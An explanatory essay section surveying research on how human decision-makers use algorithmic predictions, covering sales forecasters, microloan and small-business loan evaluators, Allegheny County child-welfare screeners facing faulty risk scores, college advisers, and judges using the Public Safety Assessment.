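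In a hypothetical example, half of the past promotions had a celebrity and raised sales by 60%, while the rest raised them by 40%. The forecaster correctly believes that a celebrity adds 20 percentage points. For a new campaign with a celebrity, she adds 20 points to the average of 50% and gets 70%, when the right answer is 60%. The average already includes half of the celebrity effect, so she should have added only 10 points.

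Fildes and colleagues tested how people use such information with management students who had all learned some forecasting. The main results come from 112 of them. Each student forecast sales of 12 supermarket products that were about to go on promotion, knowing that promotions raised sales by 50% on average. The screen showed 24 periods of past sales with one earlier promotion, a baseline forecast that excluded promotions, and up to four reasons to expect a better or worse result than usual. For example, one reason was that the company was spending twice the usual amount, and another was that negotiations with a celebrity had failed.

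These reasons had no effect on the simulated sales, but they affected the forecasts. Forecasts were about 10% lower when students saw four negative reasons than when they saw four positive ones. Students also forecast higher sales when the previous promotion had gone well, although the result of a single promotion is mostly noise.

This is stronger evidence that people adjust for worthless reasons than that they count useful ones twice. The students could not know whether earlier promotions had featured celebrities or large budgets, or whether these mattered. With so little information, staying close to 50% was safest.

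Most of the students forecast an uplift well below the 50% average. The median was only 30%, and three-quarters of the adjustments were no higher than 50%. The students did not doubt the average, since their own median guess before the experiment had also been 50%. Fildes and colleagues think that they chose a figure between the baseline forecast and the sales in the last promotion. If the baseline is 200 units and the last promotion sold 300, a forecast 60% of the way between them is 260, an uplift of 30%.

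This resembles naive advice weighting. The baseline leaves out the promotion, just as the algorithm left out B, and the students had been told so. They should have added the promotion's effect to the baseline, but they seem to have treated the baseline as a competing opinion and chosen a forecast between it and their own. In a second experiment, executives also neglected the average uplift.

### Lists that change from case to case

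The statement that the algorithm uses only A is the same for every product, so forecasters don't have to wonder why it appeared. Other systems select what to show in each case, as the job centres' software did when it picked out six factors. That selection contains information, which people may or may not take into account.

In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study an algorithm that highlights a few facts about a case instead of recommending a decision. The person deciding has no time to read the other facts, so she makes her best guess about them and then decides. Guo and Spiess compare a naive reader, who ignores why the highlighted facts were chosen, with a sophisticated reader, who knows the rule the algorithm uses to choose them and also draws conclusions from what it left out.

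Suppose a product can have any of ten problems, such as torn packaging or a late delivery. Each occurs in 10% of cases, independently of the others, and reduces sales by 20. The software shows a forecaster up to three of the problems a product has. For one product, it shows only torn packaging.

A naive forecaster assumes that each of the other nine problems still has a 10% chance of being present, so she expects 1.9 problems in total and lowers her forecast by 38 units. A sophisticated forecaster realises that there are no others, because the software had room for two more problems but included none. She correctly lowers her forecast by 20 units.

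The job counsellors faced a similar difficulty. When a candidate's rating was high, the list was designed to leave out anything in the candidate's favour, so a counsellor who took it for a fair summary would have formed too bleak a view. The score accounted for the omitted factors, but a counsellor who built her own explanation from the list might not have.

With any given rule for highlighting, sophisticated readers do at least as well as naive ones. Designers still have reason not to assume sophistication, because Guo and Spiess prove that the best rule for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. For example, a company could highlight the colour of every product that will sell well and the weight of every product that will sell badly, even if neither affects sales. A reader who knew the code could forecast perfectly, but a naive reader would learn nothing. A rule made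 for naive readers can also leave sophisticated readers with much worse forecasts than the best rule for them would.

They recommend designing for naive readers, partly because the best rule for sophisticated ones is hard to compute. That problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast general method for solving it. For naive readers, a computer can find the best rule in reasonable time as long as the number of highlighted facts has a fixed limit.

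Guo and Spiess tested a simple version on data about roughly 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home, rather than showing the same facts for every home, cut the loss (their measure of how bad the reader's errors are) by more than half. Showing ten well-chosen facts also led to a lower loss than showing all 43.

Leaving out true facts can improve a reader's estimate, as with the apartment that has one bedroom and three bathrooms. A reader who knows that bathrooms usually raise the price will overvalue this apartment if she learns that it has three, so she would do better without that fact. However, the algorithm has to recognise such cases. In Guo and Spiess's general model, it has all the information about a case before it chooses which facts to show, and if that includes the price, it can pick the facts that bring the reader's estimate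 closest to the right answer. The improvement would probably be smaller if the algorithm had to predict the price. The readers in this exercise were also simulated, and real people might not draw the conclusions that the model assumes.

### From two inputs to a real job

B was unusually easy to interpret for private information. Participants saw it as a number on the screen, so they could tell when it was small. It affected every product in the same way, and the researchers had made sure that it mattered. At work, people's extra information is more like the news about the celebrity, which sounds important whether or not it affects sales.

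This difference could change the effect of disclosing the model's inputs. A forecaster who learns that the model uses only past sales and prices also learns that it left out the celebrity, the marketing budget and whatever she heard in meetings. If most of that information doesn't help predict demand, the same disclosure that reduced errors by 25% in the experiment could lead her to make more bad adjustments. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because B always had a real effect. A useful follow-up would give participants a third number that looked as important as B but had no influence on demand, and tell them truthfully that the algorithm did not use it.

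Fildes and colleagues say that companies typically have no evidence that the reasons people give in planning meetings affect the results of promotions, although brewers have found that the weather does. They also describe an earlier case study of a pharmaceutical company, where adjusting forecasts for extra information helped only slightly and often did harm. Job counsellors in Flanders, however, did appear to know useful things about people's prospects. The value of telling people a model's inputs probably depends a great deal on the kind of workplace.

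The list of inputs can also become too long to be useful. Participants had to remember only that the algorithm used A, but the job centres' model used 95 inputs, and a counsellor with somebody sitting in front of her is unlikely to check whether a particular worry is among them. She might find it easier to use a short list of things that counsellors often hear about but the model does not use, such as a job interview next week. Long lists also make overlap more likely, since a new fact could be correlated with more of the inputs.

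Time pressure is another difference. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites research by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms when they had to decide quickly. A forecaster with several hundred products to forecast may know that the model lacks B but not stop to work out how much B matters.

Employers can find out whether their staff have valuable private information by comparing cases with the same model inputs, an approach that Guo and Spiess credit to Alur, Raghavan and Shah. Suppose a model makes the same prediction for 100 products because all their inputs are the same, and a forecaster raises the figure for 50 of them. If those 50 outsell the others by more than chance would explain, she had useful information that the model lacked. If they sell about the same, her adjustments added only noise. *Discretion in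 the Loop* studies the same question in a real workplace, where nobody has written down the formula, and examines whether and how advisers use information that the algorithm lacks.

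## Loan evaluators given more data and explanations

People can sometimes improve on a model without having any information it lacks. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that loan evaluators at a large Asian microlender, a company that makes small loans, did so by finding mistakes in how the model had processed an applicant's file. The evaluators did this only when they had both a large file on each applicant and an explanation of the model's output. Those who had just one of the two did not improve on the model. This result contrasts with the apartment experiments, where extra numbers seemed to distract people.

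### Twelve facts or about seventy

In a two-stage field experiment, Lu and Zhang varied how much information evaluators saw, whether they worked with the model, and whether they received explanations. According to *Better together* (2025), an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Lu's university, the small file held 12 facts that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. The large file added about 60 more, many of which loan officers rarely see. These included purchases of alcohol and tobacco, phone use, money spent on cards for online games, and how often the applicant visited malls, hospitals or schools.

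| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Evaluators, before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone, with the large file | 10.6% |
| Model alone, with the large file | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the large file, the model and its explanations | 3.1% |

With the small file, explanations lowered the default rate by about 2.5 percentage points compared with evaluators working alone.

Most of the improvement came from the model. Evaluators with the large file had a default rate 7.5 points lower when they also had the model and its explanations, but the model alone achieved 5.4 points of that reduction. People contributed the other 2.1 points, which is still a large reduction because it equals about 40% of the model's own default rate.

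The school gives no approval rates, and a default rate is hard to judge without one because it counts only the loans that a lender makes. Suppose the model would approve 1,000 loans, of which 52 would default. If evaluators refuse 100 of these applicants, including 24 of the future defaulters, the default rate falls from 5.2% to 3.1% (28 out of 900), but the evaluators also turn away 76 people who would have repaid. Refusing people at random would not have lowered the rate, so these evaluators have some skill at spotting risky borrowers. But the model might have done just as well if the company had set it to approve only the 900 applicants it rated safest. In a fair comparison, the evaluators and the model would approve the same number of people.

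### What made evaluators look again

Lu and Zhang based their experiment on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They expected evaluators to think more slowly when the task was hard and when there was a good example to follow. The large file made the task harder, and the model's explanation served as the example.

The researchers conclude that the additional data and the explanations together led evaluators to rethink a case. An evaluator would connect a fact she had just noticed with others she had overlooked, and these facts combined could show her that the model was wrong.

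In a hypothetical case, a woman asks for a loan to repair her motorbike, and the model recommends refusal, mainly because she spends a lot on game cards. An evaluator who has the explanation but only the 12 standard facts may find this reason odd, but has nothing to check it against. An evaluator with 70 facts and no explanation has little reason to think about game cards. An evaluator with both can see in the file that the applicant visits a school twice every weekday and hardly uses her own phone, conclude that the cards are for a child, and approve the loan.

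The allocator who blamed snow for weak handbag sales also built a story around one input. The evaluator has more information to check her story against, but she could still be wrong, because parents who spend a lot on game cards may default as often as other people who do. The default rates are evidence that such corrections did more good than harm overall, though the doubt about approval rates still applies.

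Explanations also made evaluators less resistant to the model's recommendations, according to the abstract of a talk by Zhang in Hefei University of Technology's *浅谈AI与人的商业化合作* (2022). The model's default rate was half the evaluators' own, so overriding it less often would have helped them even if they had thought no harder than before. But to do better than the model, they had to override it in the right cases.

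The other evidence for rethinking concerns gender. When the model worked alone, its decisions were biased because it relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men. Lu and Zhang found that giving evaluators both a large file and explanations narrowed the gender gap and made decisions more accurate.

Evaluators might have narrowed the gap because they already tended to favour women. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of a series of studies, describes earlier work in which human evaluators of microloans favoured women. If the model favoured men, the evaluators' own bias would have partly offset the model's without their rethinking anything. However, they should then have narrowed the gap whether or not they saw explanations, and it is not obvious why a bias towards women would have made their decisions more accurate.

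If the benefit comes from rethinking, a lender may be able to encourage it without collecting data on people's tobacco purchases. The same summary describes a later microlending experiment by Ware, Lu and colleagues, in which evaluators who received guidance on considering a borrower's perspective and circumstances deliberated more and decided more accurately.

### Disagreeing at the right time

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, examined what happened when evaluators rejected an algorithm's recommendation. The four conditions in their field experiment gave evaluators limited or rich information, with or without the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators first decided on their own, then saw the recommendation and made a final decision.

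The final decisions were better than those the evaluators or the algorithm made alone, in both correct approvals and correct refusals. Showing evaluators the algorithm's rationale increased the benefit of working together when they had a lot of information, but reduced it when they had little. One possible reason is that an evaluator who can't check the rationale against the file has to rely on her general beliefs about borrowers.

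This result is more favourable than Lu and Zhang's, in which people improved on the model in only one condition. Making their own decision first may have helped the evaluators. In the apartment experiments, too, seeing the coefficients did not stop people from catching the model's errors if they had already made their own estimate. The two papers also measured success differently, one by defaults and the other by correct approvals and refusals.

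As with the broken leg, overriding the model on weak grounds can add more errors than it corrects. Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that excessive disagreement made decisions worse, and that the gains came from a fairly small number of well-chosen corrections.

According to Lu, seeing the algorithm's rationale did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm substantially more often, but it made their overrides more selective. They were more likely to disagree, and more likely to be right, when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another or did not fit the case. Wang and colleagues call this "algorithm self-contradiction". General differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions also led to disagreement, but not to better results.

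The finding may explain why a surprising factor helped these evaluators but harmed the job counsellors' judgement. A counsellor who objected to the weight given to a college degree was relying on a belief about graduates in general, so she would make the same objection about other graduates too. An evaluator who notices that two of the algorithm's reasons don't fit together has found a problem with a particular recommendation.

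Lu also reports that, because of the corrections, evaluators refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who went on to default. A lender that looked only at its default rate could miss much of this benefit.

### Showing loan specialists less

Another way to improve decisions is to tell people less about the model's output. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 150 professional loan officers, underwriters and processors. They read simplified versions of real applications and earned $0.10 for each correct decision. In some conditions they had no AI, in others they saw its exact score, and in the remaining three they learned only whether the score was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

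Dreyfuss and Hoong had calculated in advance that 50% should work best. A correct approval earned the same bonus as a correct refusal, so participants should have approved anybody who was more likely than not to repay. (A real lender usually loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan, so its threshold would be higher.)

Hiding information can help because people don't give the score enough weight. Suppose a loan officer settles halfway between her own estimate of the chance of repayment and the AI's, although the AI's is the better one. When she learns only that the score is above 50%, she assumes it is about 75%, the average for such applicants. In both of these invented cases, she ought to approve the loan:

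| | Close case | Clear case |
|---|---|---|
| Her own estimate | 30% | 10% |
| The AI's score | 55% | 95% |
| Her decision if she sees the exact score | 42.5%, refuse | 52.5%, approve |
| Her decision if she sees "above 50%" | 52.5%, approve | 42.5%, refuse |

The simpler signal corrects the loan evaluator's mistake in the close case but causes one in the clear case, so it is useful only if she makes mistakes more often in close cases. That seems likely, because few applicants will look hopeless to her and excellent to the AI.

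In the experiment, participants who saw only whether the score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate overall than with the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than with no AI. The exact score improved accuracy by only about 2 points over no AI. Even with the simpler signal, participants were about 6 points less accurate than someone who combined all the information perfectly. They also decided about 7% faster with the simpler signal than with the exact score. Given the choice, more than half preferred a simpler signal or no AI to the exact score.

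These results don't contradict the microlending experiments. Dreyfuss and Hoong varied the detail of the AI's score, not the explanation behind it. Also, once the score was known, their participants' own judgement of an application did not help to predict repayment. They therefore did best by following the AI, and the simpler score made them do so more often.

An evaluator who can find real mistakes needs the information that the simpler signal removes. If she learns only that a score is above 50%, she cannot tell whether it is 51% or 99%. A small doubt about the game cards should change her mind at 51% but not at 99%.

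### Half an hour with the borrower

A lender therefore has to know whether its loan officers can improve on its model's advice. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company relied on human experts until 2020, then let an AI make every decision, and brought loan officers back in mid-2023. The AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what interest rate. An officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

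The researchers compared the profit on 18,490 loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the company would have earned on the AI's terms. The average profit was 13,153 yuan with the officers' terms and 12,109 with the AI's. Officers did better on 57% of loans and worse on most of the rest. The next table gives the difference in an officer's contribution to profit, as a percentage of the loan, when each circumstance applied:

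| Circumstance | Difference |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +0.46 |
| Officer noted an explanation for a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 |
| Officer and borrower had a hometown tie | −1.00 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.70 |
| Officer asked for figures the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
| Borrower had loans from other institutions | −1.47 |
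| Decision fell in the busiest hours | −0.23 |
| Decision fell around a national holiday | −0.39 |

Officers did better when they used private information in the strict sense, such as a son's offer to pay the interest, and worse when they went back over figures the AI already had. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign of algorithm aversion, but some of these officers may have been counting an input twice.

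The evidence that officers can do harm is stronger than the evidence that they help. Most of their advantage came from lending more than the AI recommended, and the estimate assumes that borrowers would have drawn less money under the AI's lower limits. When the researchers instead assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount up to those limits, most of the benefits of private information shrank and were no longer clearly different from chance. The losses linked to hometown ties and to lagging behind colleagues remained. The study also excludes applicants whom officers refused, so it cannot measure how many good borrowers they turned away.

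### Time, skill and incentives

In July 2024, the company began to judge officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number they approved. The loss associated with hometown ties fell from 1.57% of the loan to 0.31%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The gain from noting a family's support rose from 0.20% to 0.79%. This is what one would expect if officers had started using what they learned in the meetings to judge borrowers rather than to justify approvals, though other things may have changed at the same time.

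The new policy gave officers a reason to be careful but did not reduce their fatigue. In the first half of the year, decisions made in the busiest hours were no worse than others, but in the second half they cost 0.60% of the loan. Officers who now have to worry about defaults as well as their approval counts may have more to think about in the same half hour. None of these studies varied how long evaluators had for each application, so they offer only indirect evidence that extra detail requires extra time.

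Experience is a poor guide to who will use the extra detail well. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, specialists with less industry experience were less accurate without AI but improved more with it. Men and women did about equally well without AI, but men gained nearly four times as much from it because they were more willing to rely on it. In the microlending experiments, the skill that mattered was recognising when the model's reasons did not fit the applicant. That is narrower than the skill claimed in one argument Chen and colleagues quote for overruling the AI, which is that people with over ten years' experience "have better judgement than the model".

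Paying people for good results may not make them want explanations either. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* summarises an experiment in which participants whose interests matched the lender's were more likely to look at an AI's predictions but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid its explanations. They avoided explanations most when these were presented as a check on sensitive characteristics. A lender that wants its staff to catch a bias like the one from online gaming may have to show explanations by default.

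Extra detail is also useful only if it helps evaluators tell applicants apart. In an experiment described in Lu's research summary, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, some written with the help of large language models. When 15% to 30% of applicants had used a model, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers and defaults did not rise. When 60% to 75% had used one, the applications began to sound alike, and evaluators put in less effort, became more reluctant to lend and made worse loans.

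## Child-welfare screeners who could check the case record

The microlender's evaluators did best with a large file and an explanation of the model's output. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect have a large file but no explanation. For more than a year, a software fault made some of the model's scores wrong, so researchers could compare how staff responded to correct and incorrect scores.

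### The screening tool

When a teacher or relative calls the county's hotline, a call screener recommends whether to investigate the family and a supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation for some reports, such as those of sexual abuse. Since August 2016, staff have had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for most other reports. The score runs from 1 to 20, and a 20 means the child is in the 5% with the highest predicted risk.

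According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the developers built the tool from nearly 77,000 past reports and 800 variables in the county's records. The variables covered earlier reports about the family, criminal justice, mental health and addiction treatment, and, in the first version, public benefits. The first version had one model that predicted whether somebody would report the child again and another that predicted whether a judge would remove the child from home within two years. Screeners saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. Later versions predict only removal.

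Screeners can see what the caller said, the family's records and the score, but not the model's weights or a list of its inputs. The county publishes both, but it tells its own staff little about the model because it fears they would enter facts selectively to get the score they wanted.

The county still uses the tool, according to its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, but has changed what screeners see. By April 2024, a score of 18 or more for a household with a child under 16 appeared only as "high-risk protocol", and the software defaulted to an investigation. If the score was 12 or less and every child was at least seven, it defaulted to no investigation. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do.

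### Wrong scores and correct records

Between August 2016 and December 2017, some of the tool's database queries returned zeros instead of the real values. The model might therefore score a family with two earlier investigations as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with what screeners had seen (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but a few were off by more than 12 points.

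Screeners' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% of reports for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% if it was not. Investigators, who never see the score, then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

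The tool labelled the riskiest reports "mandatory", so screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss them. Staff investigated 66% of the reports with this label, but only 57% of those that had it because of an error. They were worse at catching scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Outside the highest range, inflated scores had little effect on how often staff investigated.

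De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the underlying records was a key reason for these results. The fault affected the numbers that went into the model, but not the records that screeners could open. Most of the staff had also learned to read those records before the tool existed, and newer colleagues might be less skilled at it. By the summer of 2021, at least four of nine screeners interviewed for another study had never done the job without a score.

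Screeners did this without seeing any of the model's inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of inputs could have helped or hurt. If the list had shown "earlier investigations: 0" when the file described two, a screener might have reported the fault in the first week, or she might have trusted the list and never opened the file.

### Did screeners notice the errors?

The study shows what screeners decided but not how they reasoned. Suppose a neighbour reports that two children are often alone in the evening. The family's record contains two earlier investigations, but because of the fault, the tool gives a score of 12 instead of 18. The screener reads the record and recommends an investigation. The data would be the same whether she overrode the score because she thought 12 was too low for this family or made up her mind before she looked at it.

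Screeners usually assessed a report and made a recommendation before they ran the tool, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). This order makes the second explanation plausible.

Staff did not ignore the tool altogether. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the reports whose correct score made investigation mandatory, up from 58% of similar reports before. But within this group, they investigated about the same share whether the displayed score was high or low, which would be surprising if the displayed scores had caused the increase. Perhaps having the tool changed how staff read the records in general.

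Another problem is that the recalculated scores were based on records that had sometimes changed since the call. For example, if an investigation found that a different adult with a long criminal history was responsible, the recalculated score could be higher than the original. The screener would then seem to have spotted an underestimate, when the new information had come from the investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who recalculated the scores, believe that such changes affected them less than the false zeros did.

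### Guessing what drives the score

In July 2021, researchers spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, report that most of them knew very little about how the tool worked, so they tried to find out for themselves. They bet on what the next score would be, discussed surprising ones, and ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much the score moved. Their predictions were often accurate, but their ideas about the inputs were only partly right:

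| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports about a family raise the score | They do |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | They do |
| The more people in a report, the higher the score | True of alleged victims, parents and perpetrators, but additional children lower it |
| Receiving public benefits raises the score | The model stopped using benefit records in November 2018 |
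| The allegation itself hardly matters | The broad type of allegation has counted since 2018 |

One screener told the researchers that allegations did not affect the score, then saw a score rise after adding allegations of neglect and a parent's drug or alcohol use to a report about truancy.

To justify an override, a worker has to know both that an input raises the score and why that input is misleading for this family. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the report included the child's father, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Other families had many earlier reports because separated parents kept reporting each other during a custody dispute. Workers also corrected scores that were too low, as when a caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative who was missing from the tool's data. These workers had private information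 and could explain how it changed the meaning of the score.

Other objections applied to every family of a certain kind. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about Cheng and colleagues' research, quotes a worker who said that somebody's imprisonment ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". This is doubtful as a general rule, since old convictions could still help to predict what happens to children, though it may be true of a parent who has started a new life. The worker was in the same position as the job counsellors who were sure that a degree helps people find work. A supervisor who discounted a score because the family received benefits would be making a simpler mistake, correcting for something the model no longer used.

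Even workers who were right about an input usually could not tell how much it affected the score. Suppose a family has a score of 19 and nine earlier reports, all from feuding parents. The screener is right to disregard those reports, but the mother is also being treated for addiction and there is a baby in the house. Without the nine reports, the score might be 18 or it might be 9. Screeners could run the tool without a relative to see how much that person affected the score, but they could not do the same with past reports. One screener asked for a way to do so. Small experiments could also mislead them. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 when nothing seemed to have changed.

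Secrecy did not fully prevent the manipulation that the county feared. One worker believed that allegations affected the score and avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them if that seemed likely to raise the score unfairly. Such manipulation is harder to detect than an override because the worker appears in the records to have agreed with the tool.

### Other reasons to disagree, or to agree

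Some disagreements had little to do with inputs. The tool predicts whether a judge will remove a child from home within two years, while workers mostly want to know whether the child is safe now. One supervisor objected to high scores for teenagers reported only for missing school, since truancy does not put a 15-year-old in danger. Her objection could be right even if the scores were accurate, much as a Zara manager could understand a recommended price and still want to clear the stock sooner.

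Workers also followed scores they disagreed with. Managers reviewed the number of overrides every month, and workers had to write down a reason for dismissing a mandatory report, so some investigated families against their own judgement. Workers also did not always know how much the tool influenced them. One said it had never changed a recommendation, then changed one in front of the researchers after seeing a high score.

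Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, gave much the same reasons for disagreeing with a similar tool. Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of the caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers took very high and very low scores into account and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their decision, they said that it gave too much weight to the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their minds. They did not object to such tools in principle.

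Several workers in Allegheny County wanted to know what was behind each score, and one suggested showing the three most important factors. A similar list seems to have made job counsellors' decisions about graduates worse. As of 2024, the county's plans included training in how the model works and feedback to screeners on which kinds of override improve or worsen decisions. The feedback could help because screeners rarely learn whether they were right to dismiss a report, and a list of factors wouldn't tell them.

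### Overrides and race

Black children are more likely than white children to have the kind of history that raises a score. Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions that staff made between August 2016 and May 2018 with those of an imaginary policy that investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
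| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Imaginary policy, tool alone | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The researchers conclude that workers reduced the disparity in the algorithm's decisions. The size of the reduction depends on the cut-off score. A cut-off of 15 gives one of the largest gaps of any score from 10 to 20, but the gap was smaller with workers involved at every cut-off in that range. The county says it never lets the tool decide alone.

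The county's 2024 review attributes more of the improvement to the tool. It cites Rittenhouse and colleagues, who compared reports from before and after the tool was introduced, using reports the tool did not affect to control for other changes. They estimated that the gap for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 points to 1.8. In a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, the gap in investigations halved. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant effect on disparities in Allegheny County's first 17 months with the tool.

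Cheng and colleagues' result is compatible with the county's because they compared staff who had the tool with the tool alone, while the county compared those staff with staff who had no tool. In the table, staff with the tool have the smallest gap of the three. The gap narrowed because they investigated more children of both races, with a larger increase for white children.

The gap could have shrunk even if workers had not recognised which scores were unfair. Suppose they had reversed the imaginary policy's decision for a random 27.5% of children. They would have investigated about 59% of Black children and 50% of white children, which is also a gap of 9 points. Random disagreement moves both rates towards 50%, so it narrows almost any gap.

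The evidence that workers had good reasons comes mainly from interviews held three years after these decisions, about a newer version of the tool. The researchers also showed workers the figures on race before asking what they thought of them. Workers said, for example, that they looked at the whole situation and discounted old records. These practices could well have narrowed the gap, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

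### College advisers and the swap test

Interviews can reveal what information people have that a model lacks, but not whether it improves their decisions. *Discretion in the Loop* looked for statistical evidence in a trial at Georgia State University. Students who started in 2016 had specially trained advisers, and software flagged those at risk of doing badly. The advisers recorded what they did at each meeting, choosing from 20 actions such as recommending a schedule or telling the student to book another appointment.

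The researchers' test first pairs students who look nearly identical in the university's data. In an invented example, there are 30 pairs in which an adviser told only one student to book an appointment and only one student went on to get high grades. If the adviser's choice had nothing to do with grades, the student she told to book would be the one with high grades in about 15 pairs. Suppose this happens in only seven. To check whether this could be luck, the researchers toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the two students' records of what the adviser did. They repeat this many times. Only about three in every thousand rounds of 30 tosses would give a result of seven or fewer, so the adviser's choices very probably either contain information about grades that is missing from the data or affect grades themselves.

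The analysis covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings. After the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run, five of the 20 actions passed:

| Action | What it predicted |
|---|---|
| Working on a degree plan | Higher grades |
| Recommending a schedule | Returning the next term |
| Telling the student to book an appointment | Lower grades |
| Correcting a schedule | Lower grades |
| Warning about progress towards the degree | Lower grades |

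These five actions made up 67% of the advisers' interventions, so the researchers estimate that about two-thirds were "potentially" expert. The estimate counts every use of an action that passed, whether or not that particular choice was well informed.

The researchers prove that no test of this kind can establish expertise from such data alone. If advisers chose whom to help by tossing coins, and the help worked, their choices would still predict better grades, even though the advisers knew nothing special about the students. An action can also pass the test for a trivial reason. For example, students who ask for help with next term's schedule are probably already planning to come back. Allegheny County has a similar problem. An investigation can itself lead to a child's removal, so a screener's decision may seem to have predicted an outcome it helped cause.

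The researchers also did not have the software's risk scores, so they could not tell when an adviser disagreed with it. They matched students on what the university knew at enrolment, such as school grades and family finances. An adviser who reacted to last term's poor results would therefore seem to have information that the algorithm lacked, even though an early-warning system could easily use those results.

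The advisers' notes suggest that the three actions predicted lower grades because advisers had picked out students who were already in trouble. The most common reason for telling a student to book an appointment, mentioned 109 times, was that the student had missed one or never made one. A computer could record that and add it to the model, but it would have more trouble with some of the other reasons. One adviser planned a timetable around a health condition that made it hard for the student to walk between distant classrooms. Another learned that a student was at college mainly because of pressure from their father, and looked for classes that might inspire them.

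## Judges and probation officers who know every factor in a risk score

Screeners in Allegheny County had to guess what affected a family's score. American judges who use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release people before trial can calculate any defendant's score by hand, because the tool's owners publish every factor and the points assigned to it. Judges still often depart from the score, and not knowing the inputs can't be the main reason.

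### From nine factors to a recommendation

The PSA is for adults whom the police have arrested and booked into jail. Nine factors, covering age, the current charge and criminal history, produce a score from 1 to 6 for missing a court date, another for a new arrest, and a warning flag for a new violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points. The table applies those for a new arrest to an invented defendant, a 22-year-old accused of shoplifting who already has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction, and one missed court date last year:

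| Factor | Points available | This defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 | 2 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 3 | 3 |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Past felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Past violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 0 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more | 1 |
| Past sentence to incarceration | 2 | 0 |

His seven points give him a score of 5. If he had been 23, he would have had five points and a score of 4. His score for missing court is 4, and he gets no violence flag.

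Each court system writes its own table matching the scores to release conditions, such as a monthly phone call, so the same defendant can get different recommendations in two counties. A judge who departs from a recommendation may accept the prediction but dislike the local policy. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) requires every report to list the defendant's result on all nine factors. It also advises courts never to include detention or money bail in the table.

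This is close to the loan officer's visible formula and just as crude. A pending charge adds three points whether it is for shoplifting or armed robbery. Reading the charge gives a judge information the score lacks, but raising the risk estimate merely because a charge is pending counts the pending charge twice.

### How far judges follow it

In a randomised trial in four Utah counties, judges made the first decision about bail from paper files. They saw the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account, and any criminal record they chose to look up. For some defendants they also received the PSA report, which gave the scores, the nine inputs, the past events behind those inputs, and the recommendation.

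*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 9,855 first arrests. Its counts imply that when the PSA recommended release without bail, judges demanded cash bail about 80% of the time if they had not seen the report, and 72% of the time if they had. When the PSA did not recommend release without bail, judges granted it in about 15% of cases, whether or not they had seen the report. The report therefore made judges somewhat more lenient, but they still overrode or ignored most of its recommendations to release. Because the report presented the inputs and the recommendation together, the trial can't separate their effects.

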